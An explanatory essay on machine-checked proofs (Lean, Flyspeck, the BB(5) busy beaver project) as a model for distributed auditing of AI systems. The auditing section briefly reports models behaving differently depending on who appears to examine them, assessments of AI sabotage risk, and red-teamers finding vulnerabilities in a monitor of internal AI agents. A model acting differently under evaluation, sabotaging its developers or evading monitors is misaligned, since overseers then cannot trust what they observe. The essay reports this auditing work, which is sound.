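# Crowdsourced machine-checked proofs as a model for distributed AI auditing

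## What a machine-checked proof is, and what an AI audit is

A machine-checked proof is a mathematical proof written in a language exact enough for a computer to verify every step. Large groups of people, many of them strangers, use such proofs to settle questions whose proofs no referee could check by hand. Volunteers used one to settle a question called BB(5), which involved 181 million simple abstract computers. In November 2026, the public check of an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, took one day.

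The people who examine AI systems for safety also have far more to check than they can manage alone. If strangers can share the work of checking a proof with millions of parts, perhaps they can share the work of checking an AI system too. How far this analogy holds depends on what a proof checker does and what an auditor does.

### A small theorem in Lean

A proof assistant is software that lets people write statements and proofs in a formal language and checks each step. Lean is the most popular among mathematicians, according to *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026). Its users have built mathlib, a shared library of more than two million lines that covers most of undergraduate mathematics.

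The official website of Lean gives a small example, the theorem that every whole number above 1 has a prime factor. With the variables renamed, the definition and the statement look like this:

```
def IsPrime (p : Nat) : Prop :=
  1 < p ∧ ∀ d, 1 < d → d < p → ¬ d ∣ p

theorem has_prime_factor :
  ∀ n, 1 < n → ∃ p, IsPrime p ∧ p ∣ n
```

A number p is prime under the definition if it is larger than 1 and no number d strictly between 1 and p divides it. The theorem states that every n above 1 has a prime divisor p.

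The proof has two cases. If n is prime, then n is its own prime factor. If not, some smaller number k above 1 divides n, and applying the theorem to k gives a prime that divides k and therefore n. For 60, the argument might pass to 15 and then to 5. Lean allows the theorem to be used inside its own proof only with a proof that k is smaller than n, which ensures that the chain ends and the argument isn't circular.

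The author of the proof leaves most of the routine steps to a command called `grind`, which searches for them. `grind` outputs a complete proof in Lean's basic language, and a small program called the kernel accepts or rejects it. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide to writing a kernel, calls this the de Bruijn criterion: readers can rely on the kernel's check even if the search for a proof has bugs. A bug in `grind` can waste time, but it can't get a false theorem accepted unless the kernel is also faulty.

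But the kernel cannot check that the definition of "prime" matches what mathematicians mean by the word. Suppose someone left out the condition `1 < p`. Then 1 would count as prime, because no number lies strictly between 1 and 1. Since 1 divides everything, the theorem would still be true but worthless, and Lean would accept a proof of it. So a person must read the definition and the formal statement (the theorem written in Lean's language) but can skip the proof, however long it is.

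For prime factors that means four lines, but it can mean far more. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, uses the example of the Hodge conjecture, an open problem in geometry. One formal version of the statement alone rests on more than 10,000 lines beyond mathlib, because the library still lacks some of the definitions. The burden seems manageable for ordinary research. Taylor found that roughly ten hours of classes were enough preparation for checking that AI-written Lean versions of research papers had the content right.

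### What remains to trust

The trusted base of a checked result is everything that must be right for the result to be true. It includes the kernel, the definitions, the final statement and the axioms, which are statements that proofs may use without proving them. Lean has three standard ones:

- `propext`: two statements that imply each other count as equal.
- `Quot.sound`: mathematicians may treat equivalent objects as equal, as clock arithmetic does with 13 and 1.
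- `Classical.choice`: one may pick an element from any collection that is not empty.

A single command lists the axioms behind a theorem. If an author has used the placeholder `sorry` to mark a gap in the proof or in any result it depends on, the list includes an extra axiom.

How much more checking a proof needs depends on who wrote it. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* separates honest authors, who make mistakes, from malicious ones, who may try to trick the reader or exploit a bug, and it puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the malicious group. For proofs in that group, it recommends a tool called comparator. A person first writes the theorem statement in a separate, trusted file. The tool then builds the submitted proof in a sandbox, where hostile code can do no damage, replays it through the kernel or another checker outside the sandbox, and confirms that the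 proved statement matches the trusted one. The result still depends on several assumptions: Lean's logic is sound, comparator and its sandbox work, no single bug affects all the checkers, and the trusted file states what people think it states. *Type Checking in Lean 4* adds that the hardware and operating system must also be trusted.

The assumption about bugs is the one that more people can help with, by writing independent checkers, which are separate programs that recheck proofs exported from Lean. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) presents a checker that runs 20 to 50 percent slower than Lean's own kernel and can recheck all of mathlib. A different developer wrote another checker, nanoda, in a different programming language. When several checkers are used, a false theorem gets through only if every one of them has a fault that accepts it. Such a fault is called a soundness bug, and Lean's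 own kernel had one in July 2026.

### Finding an answer and checking it

A certificate is data that comes with an answer and lets others check the answer with far less work than finding it would take. For example, suppose someone has to find two whole numbers above 1 whose product is 8,051. If they try the primes in order, they will fail 22 times before finding that 83 × 97 works. That pair of factors is the certificate, and anyone can check it with one multiplication. The difference in work grows fast with the size of the number. No published method can factor a well-chosen 600-digit number in a practical time on today's computers, but a laptop can multiply the factors almost instantly.

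Checking a certificate doesn't require trusting its author. Multiplying the factors tests a factorization equally well whether they came from a professor, an anonymous teenager, a buggy program or somebody who wants to mislead. A formal proof is also a certificate, checked by the kernel instead of by multiplication. A project that asks for formal proofs can therefore accept work from people nobody has vetted, and contributors can build on one another's results without reading the proofs, though they still depend on somebody having read the statements.

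Checking a proof is easier than producing one, but it can still take a lot of computing power. When Anthropic asked the Xena post's author to look at a 13-million-line Lean proof, the author's machine ran out of memory. The check had to wait for a borrowed computer with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, a kind of machine few volunteers own.

### One example or every case

The factors of 8,051 prove that it has a divisor other than 1 and itself. This is an existence claim, so one example is enough. The claim that 8,053 has no such divisor is universal, so its proof needs an argument that covers every candidate. Finding that 7 does not divide 8,053 leaves 11 and 13 open. If 8,053 were a product of two whole numbers above 1, the smaller could not exceed the square root, which is about 89.7, so some prime up to 89 would divide 8,053. None of the 24 primes in that range does.

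The theorem about prime factors covers infinitely many numbers, so checking them one by one would never finish. The formal proof covers them all in about ten lines. The main advantage of a proof assistant over ordinary certificates is that it makes universal claims as easy to give a stranger to check as a pair of factors.

It can do so for software as well. In the talk *Lean*, Lean's chief architect, de Moura (2026), described a general-purpose AI that translated the compression library zlib into Lean. The translation passed the library's test suite, and the AI then proved it correct. The theorem guarantees that decompressing the compressed data returns the original for every input smaller than one gibibyte, at every compression level, whereas the tests cover only the inputs somebody thought to try. A person finds details like the size limit only by reading the formal statement. The guarantee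 applies to the program's Lean source code, so anyone who runs a compiled version also has to trust the compiler.

Compression is well suited to machine-checked proof because "correct" has an exact definition that fits on one line. Nobody has an equally exact definition of a harmless chatbot answer, so many of the claims people most want to make about AI systems have no formal statement to prove.

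The difference between existence claims and universal claims still applies to AI audits. One reproducible failure shows that a system can fail in a certain way. Showing that it never fails in that way would require accounting for every input anyone might send, which a clean test record does not do. Tests can support a claim about rates. If a system fails in one run out of 1,000, the chance that 3,000 independent runs all succeed is 0.999 to the power 3,000, or about 5 percent. So 3,000 clean runs are fairly good evidence that the failure rate is below one in 1,000 on inputs like those tested, but an attacker will look for inputs unlike them.

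### What AI auditors examine

An AI audit is an examination of an AI system, or of claims about it, by people who did not build it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter definition for companies whose models are no more than a year behind the best. In these audits, auditors have deep access to non-public information and use it to verify a company's claims and to judge its systems and practices against relevant standards.

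The most familiar kind of AI audit examines a model's behaviour. Auditors use evaluations, which are repeatable tests of what a system does or can do, and red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make the system fail in order to find its flaws. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the most capable models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 before their release in 2026.

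Auditors also examine a developer's written claims. In 2025 Anthropic argued that the risk of sabotage by its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models was "very low but not negligible", and that this assessment would also hold for some future models. METR, which had access to an unredacted draft, assessed that argument in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). The claim is close to a universal one, so no single observation could establish it, although one bad enough incident could refute it. The reviewers therefore had to weigh reasoning and evidence. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models covertly subvert their developers, proposes in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) to build whole audits this way, with outsiders trying to verify or falsify each of a developer's safety claims.

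An audit can also examine the company's safety procedures. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that many risks depend as much on the controls around a model as on the model itself, and that some of the worst may arise inside the company long before release, so a test of the finished model would come too late. In 2026 one employee of METR and one of Redwood Research, another safety group, spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal AI agents. They found several new vulnerabilities. Each was a useful existence result, but finding none would not have shown that the monitoring was sound.

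### Who audits, and why scale is a problem

At the end of 2026, a few organisations do most of this work. Government institutes in Britain and the United States test models before release, and Brundage and colleagues report that developers fixed safety problems those tests had found. In October, Anthropic announced that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access, and named SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as further evaluators (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). In November, OpenAI announced embedded assessments with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*). NPR reported that many safety researchers think OpenAI's programme falls far short of what the company had promised (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

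Demand for AI audits is about to grow. Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026. The pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for finishing an audit.

It is unclear who will do all this. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role in the development team, and that any role without one goes unaudited. Anthropic and Accenture each plan to invest $1 billion or more over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Anthropic conceded in the same announcement that no standards yet exist for what embedded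 evaluators should see or how they should report.

An AI system can also change after it is audited, whereas a proved theorem stays proved. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks, as developers change the model or the software around it and users change their habits. A model, unlike a theorem, can also respond differently depending on who is examining it. Krywko describes an experiment in which Transluce kept the tasks the same and varied who the user appeared to be. The effects were small on average, but the answers tended to be more cautious when the user appeared to work for an AI company.

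More people would help with some of this, but only where companies can let outsiders look, since Brundage and colleagues think many relevant details should stay confidential. Volunteers' contributions also have to be checked. A computer can check a Lean proof of an agreed statement given some time, but when a volunteer reports that a model misbehaved, somebody has to reproduce the behaviour and judge whether it counts as a failure, and two competent people may disagree.

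Besides a checker, the proof projects had organisers who cut large problems into pieces that people could work on separately, kept public lists of what was still open, and decided who could change what. How much of the projects' success depended on the checker, and how much on this organisation, matters for AI auditing. Auditors could copy much of the organisation now, but for most of the claims they examine, they would have to do without the checker or find a substitute.

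## Flyspeck: a computer proof that referees could not certify

In August 1998 the mathematician Thomas Hales and his former student Samuel Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture. Johannes Kepler had asserted in 1611 that no arrangement of equal balls is denser than the pyramid in which grocers stack oranges, where the balls fill about 74 percent of the space. The proof combined 300 pages of text with extensive computer calculations. The *Annals of Mathematics* asked twelve people to referee it, while most journals ask between one and three for a paper.

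The referees ran a seminar on the proof for three years. Every assertion they checked in detail was essentially correct, but they couldn't check them all. Mark Adams, in *Proof Auditing Formalised Mathematics* (2016), reports that after five years they had found no error and could say only that they were "99% certain". Hales (2022) recalls in *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* that they then became exhausted and quit. The referees had not fully certified the proof when the *Annals* published a short version in 2005 and another journal published the full proof in 2006.

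Much of the trouble lay in the code, which Hales, Harrison and colleagues admit in *A Revision of the Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* was very hard to check. Hales alone had written more than 50,000 lines, and some calculations cited in the text were missing from the website that was supposed to hold them. To make the programs fast enough for 1990s computers, the programmers had used intricate shortcuts, often without explanatory comments. The code also changed the processor's rounding rule in at least 400 places, and each change affected every later calculation. The referees only glanced at the 2,000 lines of Java that listed the possible counterexamples.

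In January 2003 Hales announced a project to replace the referees' judgement with a formal proof. The name, Flyspeck, comes from the initials of "Formal Proof of Kepler". The project finished in August 2014, after about 20 person-years of work.

### From infinitely many balls to a finite list

The formal statement avoids the word "density". It takes balls of radius 1 and records only their centres, so any two centres are at least 2 apart. For every such packing, the theorem states, there is a number c such that for every radius r of at least 1, the number N of centres within distance r of the origin satisfies

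N ≤ πr³/√18 + cr²

Dividing by r³ turns this into Kepler's claim. Apart from effects at the edge, the left side becomes the share of a large ball that the small balls fill. The right side becomes π/√18, or about 0.74, plus an error of c/r that goes to zero as r grows.

The proof reduces this to a claim about one ball and its near neighbours. A neighbour whose centre is at distance t from the middle ball's centre, with t between 2 and 2.52, scores (2.52 − t)/0.52, so a ball touching the middle one scores 1 and a ball at distance 2.52 scores 0. The claim is that the scores never add up to more than 12. In the grocer's pyramid every ball touches twelve others, so the total is exactly 12. Thirteen neighbours at distance 2.03 would score about 12.25, so the proof has to show that they can't all fit.

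Any arrangement that broke the bound would produce a graph, a network of points and lines that records which neighbours are close to each other. Hales calls the graphs that could arise this way "tame". One computation lists all the tame graphs, and a second shows that no real arrangement of balls matches any of them. The second relies on hundreds of inequalities about distances and angles, which a third computation proves.

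### Dividing the text among people

Before anyone could formalise the text, Hales rewrote it as a "blueprint", which he published as a book in 2012. He kept the chapters as independent as possible and broke long proofs into short lemmas so that many people could work at once. He also adopted Christian Marchal's simpler way of dividing space. The American Mathematical Society's review of the book, *Dense sphere packings* (2015), describes the result as a second proof, independent of the first.

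According to Adams, the text contained about 700 lemmas, each with a cash bounty. Hales assigned them to anyone who asked. Contributors could write a proof in any style, as long as it proved the agreed statement under the agreed name and added no axioms. Hales reran each submission before accepting it. About ten people succeeded. The main groups, in Pittsburgh, Munich and Hanoi, often travelled to see one another, so the contributors were hardly strangers, but a larger crowd could have used the same arrangement.

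### Graphs and linear programs

Gertrud Bauer and Tobias Nipkow formalised the list of tame graphs in Isabelle, a proof assistant. Their program starts from a polygon and divides its faces in every permitted way, dropping branches that can't lead to a tame graph. They proved that the program never drops a tame graph, an error that could conceal a counterexample. It may keep some graphs that aren't tame, but these only add cases to rule out later. The final run went through about two billion graphs in a few hours and produced a list of 18,762.

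The rest of the project used a different proof assistant, HOL Light, whose kernel is only a few hundred lines long. For each graph on the list, the distances and angles in a matching arrangement of balls would have to satisfy a set of inequalities. The team simplified these into linear ones, which contain no squares or products of variables, and showed that they contradict each other. Hales, Adams and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture*, give a small example:

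- x − 1.42y ≤ 3.15
- x + y ≤ 6
- x ≥ 5 and y ≥ 0

Multiplying the first line by 0.704 and adding the second almost cancels the y terms and leaves 1.704x + 0.00032y ≤ 8.2176. Since y isn't negative, x is at most 4.83, which contradicts x ≥ 5. The multipliers 0.704 and 1 are a certificate that the inequalities can't all hold. An ordinary solver searched for such multipliers, and HOL Light only had to check the arithmetic, so nobody had to trust the solver.

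For about half the graphs, the simplified inequalities were too loose to contradict each other. A program then split the problem into cases, such as x ≤ a and x ≥ a, and tried each case with its extra inequality. This produced 43,078 linear programs in all, which one computer could check in about 15 hours.

### Splitting the inequalities and putting them back together

The nonlinear inequalities took far more computing. Proving a typical one means showing that an expression is negative at every point of a box with up to six dimensions, one for each edge of a tetrahedron. The box contains infinitely many points, so the proof works with whole ranges of numbers at once.

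Suppose the task is to show that x − arctan x is positive for every x from 1 to 2. On that range, arctan x lies between about 0.785 and 1.108. Subtracting the ranges puts the difference between −0.108 and 1.215, which doesn't prove the claim because the lower bound is negative. The estimate is poor because it ignores that both terms contain the same x. Splitting the range at 1.5 gives better bounds. The difference is at least 1 − 0.983 = 0.017 on the left half and at least 1.5 − 1.108 = 0.392 on the right half, so it is positive for every x from 1 to 2.

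Cutting alone is too expensive in six dimensions, where halving every side once gives 64 boxes and halving again gives 4,096. Flyspeck therefore used sharper estimates that take account of how fast the expression changes. On the example these give a range from 0.108 to 0.927 without any cut. (Splitting a domain into boxes is also a way to verify small neural networks.) The full calculation went as follows:

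1. The team divided the domains of the inequalities to produce more than 23,000 separate inequalities.
2. For each one, an ordinary program searched for further cuts that would make the estimates good enough, and recorded them.
3. HOL Light followed the record and proved a theorem. It did all the arithmetic by logical inference, without using the processor's own floating-point numbers, which made it much slower than the 1998 code.
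4. The team spread this work over about 600 sessions of HOL Light on Microsoft's Azure cloud. It took about 5,000 processor-hours but, with 32 cores running in parallel, less than a week.
5. A modified version of HOL Light combined the pieces into one theorem.

The last step guarded against losing a piece while handing out the work and against two sessions using the same name for different things. Each session saved a fingerprint (a short code computed from a text) of every theorem it proved, together with all the definitions, types and axioms behind the theorem. The modified HOL Light accepted a piece only if it found a matching fingerprint, then derived the original inequalities from the accepted pieces. The derivation would have failed if a piece had been missing, just as a result for the range from 1 to 1.5 doesn't give one for the range from 1 to 2.

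A fingerprint identifies what a session is supposed to have proved but contains no evidence that the session proved it. Anyone able to write to the disk could have forged one. That was acceptable because the team ran the machines itself, but a project that took results from strangers would have to rerun their work. Rerunning was possible but took a lot of computation. A second check at Radboud University in October 2014 used about 9,370 processor-hours over six days and gave identical results. By contrast, the project could have accepted the multipliers for the linear programs from anybody.

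### The joint between two proof assistants

According to Flyspeck's completion announcement, the final theorem in HOL Light states that the Kepler conjecture follows if the nonlinear inequalities hold and the list of tame graphs is complete. The fingerprint method dealt with the inequalities. The list was never proved complete in HOL Light. Hales copied the Isabelle statement of completeness and all its definitions into HOL Light by hand.

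No automatic translation from Isabelle to HOL Light was available. A tool for this was no longer maintained, and part of the Isabelle proof relied on converting definitions into a program and running it, which HOL Light's kernel does not allow. Hales and colleagues argue that the result must still hold in both systems. Each graph has at most 15 points, so the result could in principle be written as a huge but finite statement in true-or-false logic, and such statements have the same truth value in both systems.

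This argument helps only if the Isabelle and HOL Light versions state the same theorem, though some copying errors would be harmless. If the HOL Light definition of "tame" were accidentally too narrow, the copied statement would still be true, and HOL Light would have checked that the rest of the proof worked with the narrower definition. But if the definition let in a graph that Isabelle excludes, or the list were missing a graph, HOL Light could be assuming something false. The team reduced the risk of a missing graph by generating both lists from the same file.

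Hales (2022) calls the hand translation the weakest link in the project. In 2018 other members of the team produced a mostly automatic translation, and experiments suggested that HOL Light could verify the list in about 3,000 hours. When Hales wrote, the work was unfinished, and somebody still had to compare the new translation with the old one. The criticism seems right, but an auditor would only need to compare a limited set of definitions, which requires no deep mathematics.

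### What was wrong with the original proof

Formalisation corrected hundreds of small errors. In the *Revision*, Hales and colleagues list many that they had found by the end of 2008, most of them minor. These are some of the more substantial ones:

- A constant printed as 0.2274 should have been 0.02274.
- A list of cases left out one type of configuration.
- The definition of two constants had dropped out of the published version, although it was in a preprint from 2002.
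- One lemma claimed a bound that didn't follow from the theorem it cited. The repair needed a new argument and several new computer calculations.

The most serious gap was in the part called the main estimate. The proof simplified certain regions by sliding a group of balls, without changing the group's shape, until the region's boundary became a simple polygon. Hales and Ferguson had overlooked the possibility that another ball might block the way. This can't happen, but proving so takes about 13 pages. The authors noticed the gap while spelling out the argument for the blueprint, not because a kernel rejected the proof.

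The formal work on the graphs found a different kind of error, a bug in how the Java program handled symmetry. The 1998 calculation happened not to run the faulty lines, but in an early draft of the blueprint the bug caused the program to miss two graphs. A reader would have had little chance of noticing two missing entries in a list of thousands, but a proof that the list is complete doesn't rely on readers to spot omissions.

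None of these errors made the theorem false. But because the team formalised a rewritten proof, Hales and colleagues say they can't certify the original text or code as error-free. Strictly speaking, Flyspeck proved the Kepler conjecture but did not establish that the 1998 proof was correct, which is what the referees had been asked to judge.

### Auditing a finished formal proof

Adams thought that a formal proof also needed checking, and that almost nobody was doing it. He gives six reasons why a sceptic might doubt one. Three concern the trusted base: a wrong formal statement or definition, an added axiom that contradicts the others, and soundness bugs, which earlier versions of all four of the systems he discusses had. He adds three more:

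- The files may not run, or may not produce the claimed theorem.
- The theorem on the screen may not be the theorem in memory. HOL Light allows a variable to be named "!y. y", which looks like the phrase "for every y", so a trivial theorem can look like an absurd one.
- Parts proved in separate sessions or systems may not fit together.

He also argues that an auditor should assume malicious intent. Flyspeck paid for lemmas, and a contributor who knew of a back door might have used it to collect the money.

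To show that a proof script could fool HOL Light, Adams printed a doctored extract from Flyspeck's files. He had changed a power of 2 in a trigonometric formula to a power of 4, which made the theorem false, and HOL Light still accepted the proof. HOL Light proof scripts are ordinary computer programs, and one of Flyspeck's files contained a helper function, `eval`, that could bypass the kernel and label any suitably shaped data as a theorem. Adams needed one extra line and one call to `eval`. A reader would have had to spot them among some 450,000 lines, in which the name `eval` also had more than 30 harmless uses. So a checker makes it safe to accept work from strangers only if their files can't bypass it.

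He proposes auditing the project without reading its files. The auditor first reruns the project in its own proof assistant, then exports the elementary steps of the proof and replays them in a single session of a more trustworthy system, where contributors' programs never run. Finally, the auditor inspects that system's display settings, its axioms, the final theorem and every definition the theorem depends on. The export would have failed on the doctored extract. The comparator tool for Lean works on a similar principle.

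Adams tried the process on the main text of Flyspeck, which took about 3.5 hours to run and about 7 to export. He replayed the steps in HOL Zero, a system he had designed for trustworthiness, and in a stripped-down HOL Light. In both, the final theorem matched the original, and the proof had added no axioms to HOL Zero. He also read the statement of the Kepler conjecture and the definition of a packing, and found both correct.

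Adams's audit left a lot out. The theorem he replayed takes the results of all three computations as assumptions, and he didn't examine the definitions of terms such as distance and ball. He also points out that he wasn't independent, having been one of Flyspeck's two project managers. Hales and colleagues write that the import into HOL Zero "effectively eliminates any risk of error in the proof". That is fair for the reasoning in the main text but too strong for the project as a whole. Adams estimated that replaying the inequalities in one session might take a month of processing, and he wasn't sure that the tools of the time could combine all the parts of the proof. If they couldn't, people would have to check by hand how the parts fit together.

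### Hales's second thoughts

In his 2022 retrospective, Hales also thinks the team broke a cardinal rule by verifying code that wasn't written with verification in mind. The program for generating planar graphs dated from around 1993, and its data format stored the same information several times. The old Java program had been translated into ML, then Isabelle, then HOL Light, and Hales had to prove facts about the last translation, which he found very unpleasant.

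The rest of the project supports him. For the linear programs, the team checked only the solver's certificates, which was relatively easy, and didn't verify the solver itself. A few multipliers can show that a set of inequalities is contradictory, but the team had no similarly short certificate to show that a list of graphs is complete, so somebody had to verify a program that generates them. When there is no such certificate, Hales advises choosing or writing a program suited to the job, and he notes that other programs existed.

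He also describes the collaboration as an anarchy that was at times barely under control. The project ended up with three subtly different list libraries. Inside HOL Light, this slowed the work but didn't threaten the result, because the kernel would have rejected a proof that confused them. But the kernel couldn't check the connection to Isabelle, and differences between definitions were a real danger there.

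Hales thinks checking the inequalities wastes a lot of computing, for instance by recalculating the same bounds each time a box is split, and that better methods might bring the whole verification down to a single laptop. This matters for trust as well as convenience. He reports that at least three parties have checked every part of Flyspeck: the team, Josef Urban and an anonymous referee. But the completion announcement credits Urban as a contributor, so the referee is the only clear outsider. Anyone with a laptop can check the main text in about five hours. If checking the inequalities took as little computing, more outsiders might do that too.

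A new proof in a single system would remove the joint. Morrison's *Kepler conjecture (optimal sphere packing in ℝ³)* submits the theorem as a challenge problem for Lean, with a formal statement that defines density directly as the fraction of space covered. AI may reduce the labour. *Progress in Formalizing Sphere Packing in Dimension 8* (Hariharan, Birkbeck and colleagues, 2026) reports that a proof of the eight-dimensional counterpart of Kepler's problem passed formal verification in Lean in February 2026, and that an AI model called Gauss did the final stages. But the original eight-dimensional proof is much shorter than Hales and Ferguson's and has nothing comparable to Flyspeck's 23,000 inequalities.

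## BB(5): 181 million Turing machines settled by volunteers

The volunteers who settled BB(5) between 2022 and 2024 had no proof to start from, unlike Flyspeck's contributors, who formalised an existing proof following a plan by the mathematician who had found it. The project's own paper, *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025), reports that most contributors had no academic affiliation and had never met in person. An anonymous contributor with the username mxdys completed the proof.

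The problem concerns Turing machines, which are very simple abstract computers. A Turing machine has an endless tape of cells that each hold a 0 or a 1, a head that reads one cell at a time, a few internal states, and a table of instructions. Each instruction covers one combination of state and symbol, and specifies which symbol to write, whether to move left or right, and which state to enter next. The machine halts when it reaches a combination that has no instruction.

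In 1962 Tibor Radó defined S(n) as the largest number of steps that any halting n-state machine takes when it starts on a tape full of zeros. S(5) is also called BB(5). By 1983 mathematicians had proved that the first four values are 1, 6, 21 and 107. In 1989 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a five-state machine that halts after 47,176,870 steps. Anyone can run it and count, so the machine is a certificate that S(5) is at least that large. Proving that S(5) is exactly 47,176,870 requires showing that every other five-state machine either halts within that many steps or never halts. Allen Brady, who had proved the value of S(4), predicted in 1990 that nobody would ever prove this.

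Running a machine can show that it halts, but not that it runs forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no single method can decide this for all machines, and even small machines can be very hard to settle. One 25-state machine halts only if Goldbach's conjecture is false (if some even number above 2 is not the sum of two primes). A proof of the value of S(25) would therefore have to settle the conjecture. Before 2024, nobody knew whether a five-state machine could be that hard to settle.

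### From 16.7 trillion machines to 181 million

A five-state table has ten entries. Each can be blank or hold one of 20 instructions (two symbols, two directions, five states), so there are 21¹⁰ = 16,679,880,978,201 possible tables. Most of them are redundant. Tree normal form, a method from Brady's doctoral thesis, avoids most of the redundancy by filling in an entry only when the machine needs it:

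1. Start with an empty table. The machine halts at once, because state A has no instruction for reading a 0.
2. Make one copy of the machine for each way of filling that entry, and run the copies.
3. Whenever a copy halts at a blank entry, make new copies with that entry filled in each possible way.
4. Whenever someone proves that a copy never halts, stop there. It never reaches its remaining blank entries, so filling them would change nothing.

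A machine whose first instruction is "write 0, move right, stay in A" moves right forever. The other nine entries can be filled or left blank in 21⁹ ways, about 794 billion, and this one observation settles all of those machines.

Swapping the names of states C and D doesn't change what a machine does, so the method also introduces new states only in alphabetical order. It considers only machines that move right first, because those that move left first are their mirror images. These two rules leave four of the 20 options for the first entry: write 0 or 1, move right, and either stay in A or go to B. The method also skips completely filled tables, because a machine with no blank entry can't halt.

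The result is 181,385,789 machines, of which 48,379,894 halt and 133,005,895 don't. Nobody could have known the total in advance, because a branch of the tree continues only if its machine halts, which makes counting the machines as hard as finding S(5).

Tree normal form would be risky if the program that lists the machines left one out, because the missing machine might run for longer than 47,176,870 steps. In the final proof, the listing program is written in the proof assistant Coq (now called Rocq), and a lemma proves that the listed machines are enough to determine S(5). The program queues machines that still need attention, and the proof succeeds only if the queue ends up empty. Flyspeck had similarly included a proof that its program never drops a tame graph from its list.

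### The pipeline of deciders

A decider is a program that tries to settle whether a given Turing machine halts. It answers "halts", "never halts" or "unknown". An "unknown" does no harm, since the machine simply goes on to the next decider. But a single wrong "never halts" among 133 million could make the theorem false. Blanchard and colleagues give these counts for a slightly simplified version of the pipeline:

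| Method | Never halt | Halt |
|---|---|---|
| Loops | 126,994,099 | 48,379,711 |
| n-gram Closed Position Set | 6,005,142 | 0 |
| Repeated Word List | 6,577 | 0 |
| Finite Automata Reduction | 23 | 0 |
| Weighted Finite Automata Reduction | 17 | 0 |
| Running the machine for up to 47,176,870 steps | 0 | 183 |
| Individual proofs | 13 | 0 |
| Reduction to a machine already settled | 24 | 0 |
| Total | 133,005,895 | 48,379,894 |

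(A breakdown of the n-gram figure elsewhere in the paper adds up to four fewer. Coq checks the proof, but nobody's kernel checks the article about it.)

The loop decider settles nearly 97 percent of the machines by running each for at most 130 steps. It checks whether each one goes through the same sequence of states and symbols twice in a row, either in the same place or further along the tape with only untouched cells ahead. A machine that does this will repeat the sequence forever.

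Most of the other deciders look for a closed set. This is a collection of situations that includes the starting position, that no step can leave, and in which the machine never halts. If a machine has a closed set, it runs forever. Here is a small machine that needs one:

| State | Reads 0 | Reads 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | write 1, move right, go to B | write 1, move left, stay in A |
| B | write 1, move right, go to C | write 1, move right, stay in B |
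| C | write 1, move left, go to A | no instruction |

The machine writes three 1s, then sweeps back and forth over them, adding three more on each round trip. The loop decider can't settle it because each sweep is longer than the last. The machine would halt only if it read a 1 in state C.

For the closed set, take the blank starting tape together with every situation in which the 1s form one unbroken block and the head is in one of these places:

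- in state A, on the block or on the 0 just to the left of it
- in state B, on the block or on the 0 just to the right of it
- in state C, on the 0 just to the right of it

The last step is to check that each of the five instructions leads from one of these situations to another. In state A, the head moves left along the block until it reaches the 0 to the left of it. It writes a 1 there, which lengthens the block, and turns back in state B. (On the first step, that 1 is the whole block, and the head enters state B just to the right of it.) In state B, the head moves right along the block, adds a 1 at the end and steps onto the next 0 in state C. In state C, it adds another 1 and steps back onto the block in state A. No step leaves the set, and the set contains no situation in which the head reads a 1 in state C, so the machine never halts.

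These five short checks cover infinitely many situations. A five-state table has five more entries, which this machine never uses, so the same checks settle all 21⁵ = 4,084,101 machines that differ only in how those entries are filled or left blank.

The n-gram decider finds closed sets automatically by tracking only n cells on each side of the head. It lists every such view that might occur. When a move brings a new cell into view, the decider tries every continuation that fits the strings it has recorded on that side. If it reaches a blank entry, it returns "unknown". If the list stops growing, it returns "never halts". On the example, n = 1 fails because the decider has recorded both a 0 and a 1 to the right of the head, so it can't rule out that C will read a 1. With n = 2, it records 00, 10 and 11 on the right but never 01. A 0 on that side is therefore always followed by another 0,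 so C always reads a 0 and the list closes.

The decider may consider situations that never arise, which makes it return "unknown" more often than necessary but can't make it wrongly return "never halts". This simple method settles 99.89 percent of the non-halting machines that the loop decider leaves undecided, partly thanks to a variant that also records on each cell which states recently visited it.

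For the two automata methods, contributors' programs found the closed sets in advance. The proof contains 40 of them as certificates, which Coq checks without searching. Flyspeck treated its linear programs the same way.

### Thirteen machines that needed their own proofs

No decider in the pipeline could settle the last 13 machines, about one in 14 million. One of them, Skelet #1, enters a loop only after more than 5.41 × 10⁵¹ steps, and the loop is over 8 billion steps long. At a trillion steps a second, a computer would need more than 10³² years to reach the loop. Skelet #10 counts in a number system based on the Fibonacci sequence, in two places at once. Skelet #17 carries out a disguised version of the Gray code, a way of counting in which only one digit changes at a time. It was the last machine to be settled and has an article to itself. Its Coq proof is almost 7,000 lines long.

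People had to work out what each of these machines was doing before they could prove anything about it. Contributors Maja Kądziołka and Jason Yuen wrote 12 of the 13 proofs in Coq, and mxdys later reused them. The proof for Skelet #17 came from mxdys in May 2024.

### Why outsiders could not verify the earlier attempts

Georgi Georgiev, known as Skelet, published a program in 2003 that he said settled all but 43 five-state machines. The program was about 6,000 lines of Pascal with no documentation, so others could run it but could hardly check its answers. In 2008 Joachim Hertel reported that his program left 1,000 machines unsettled and that he had settled 900 of those by hand. He described his method, but Blanchard and colleagues know of no public copy of the code or the 900 proofs. They add that checking the proofs would have been tedious anyway.

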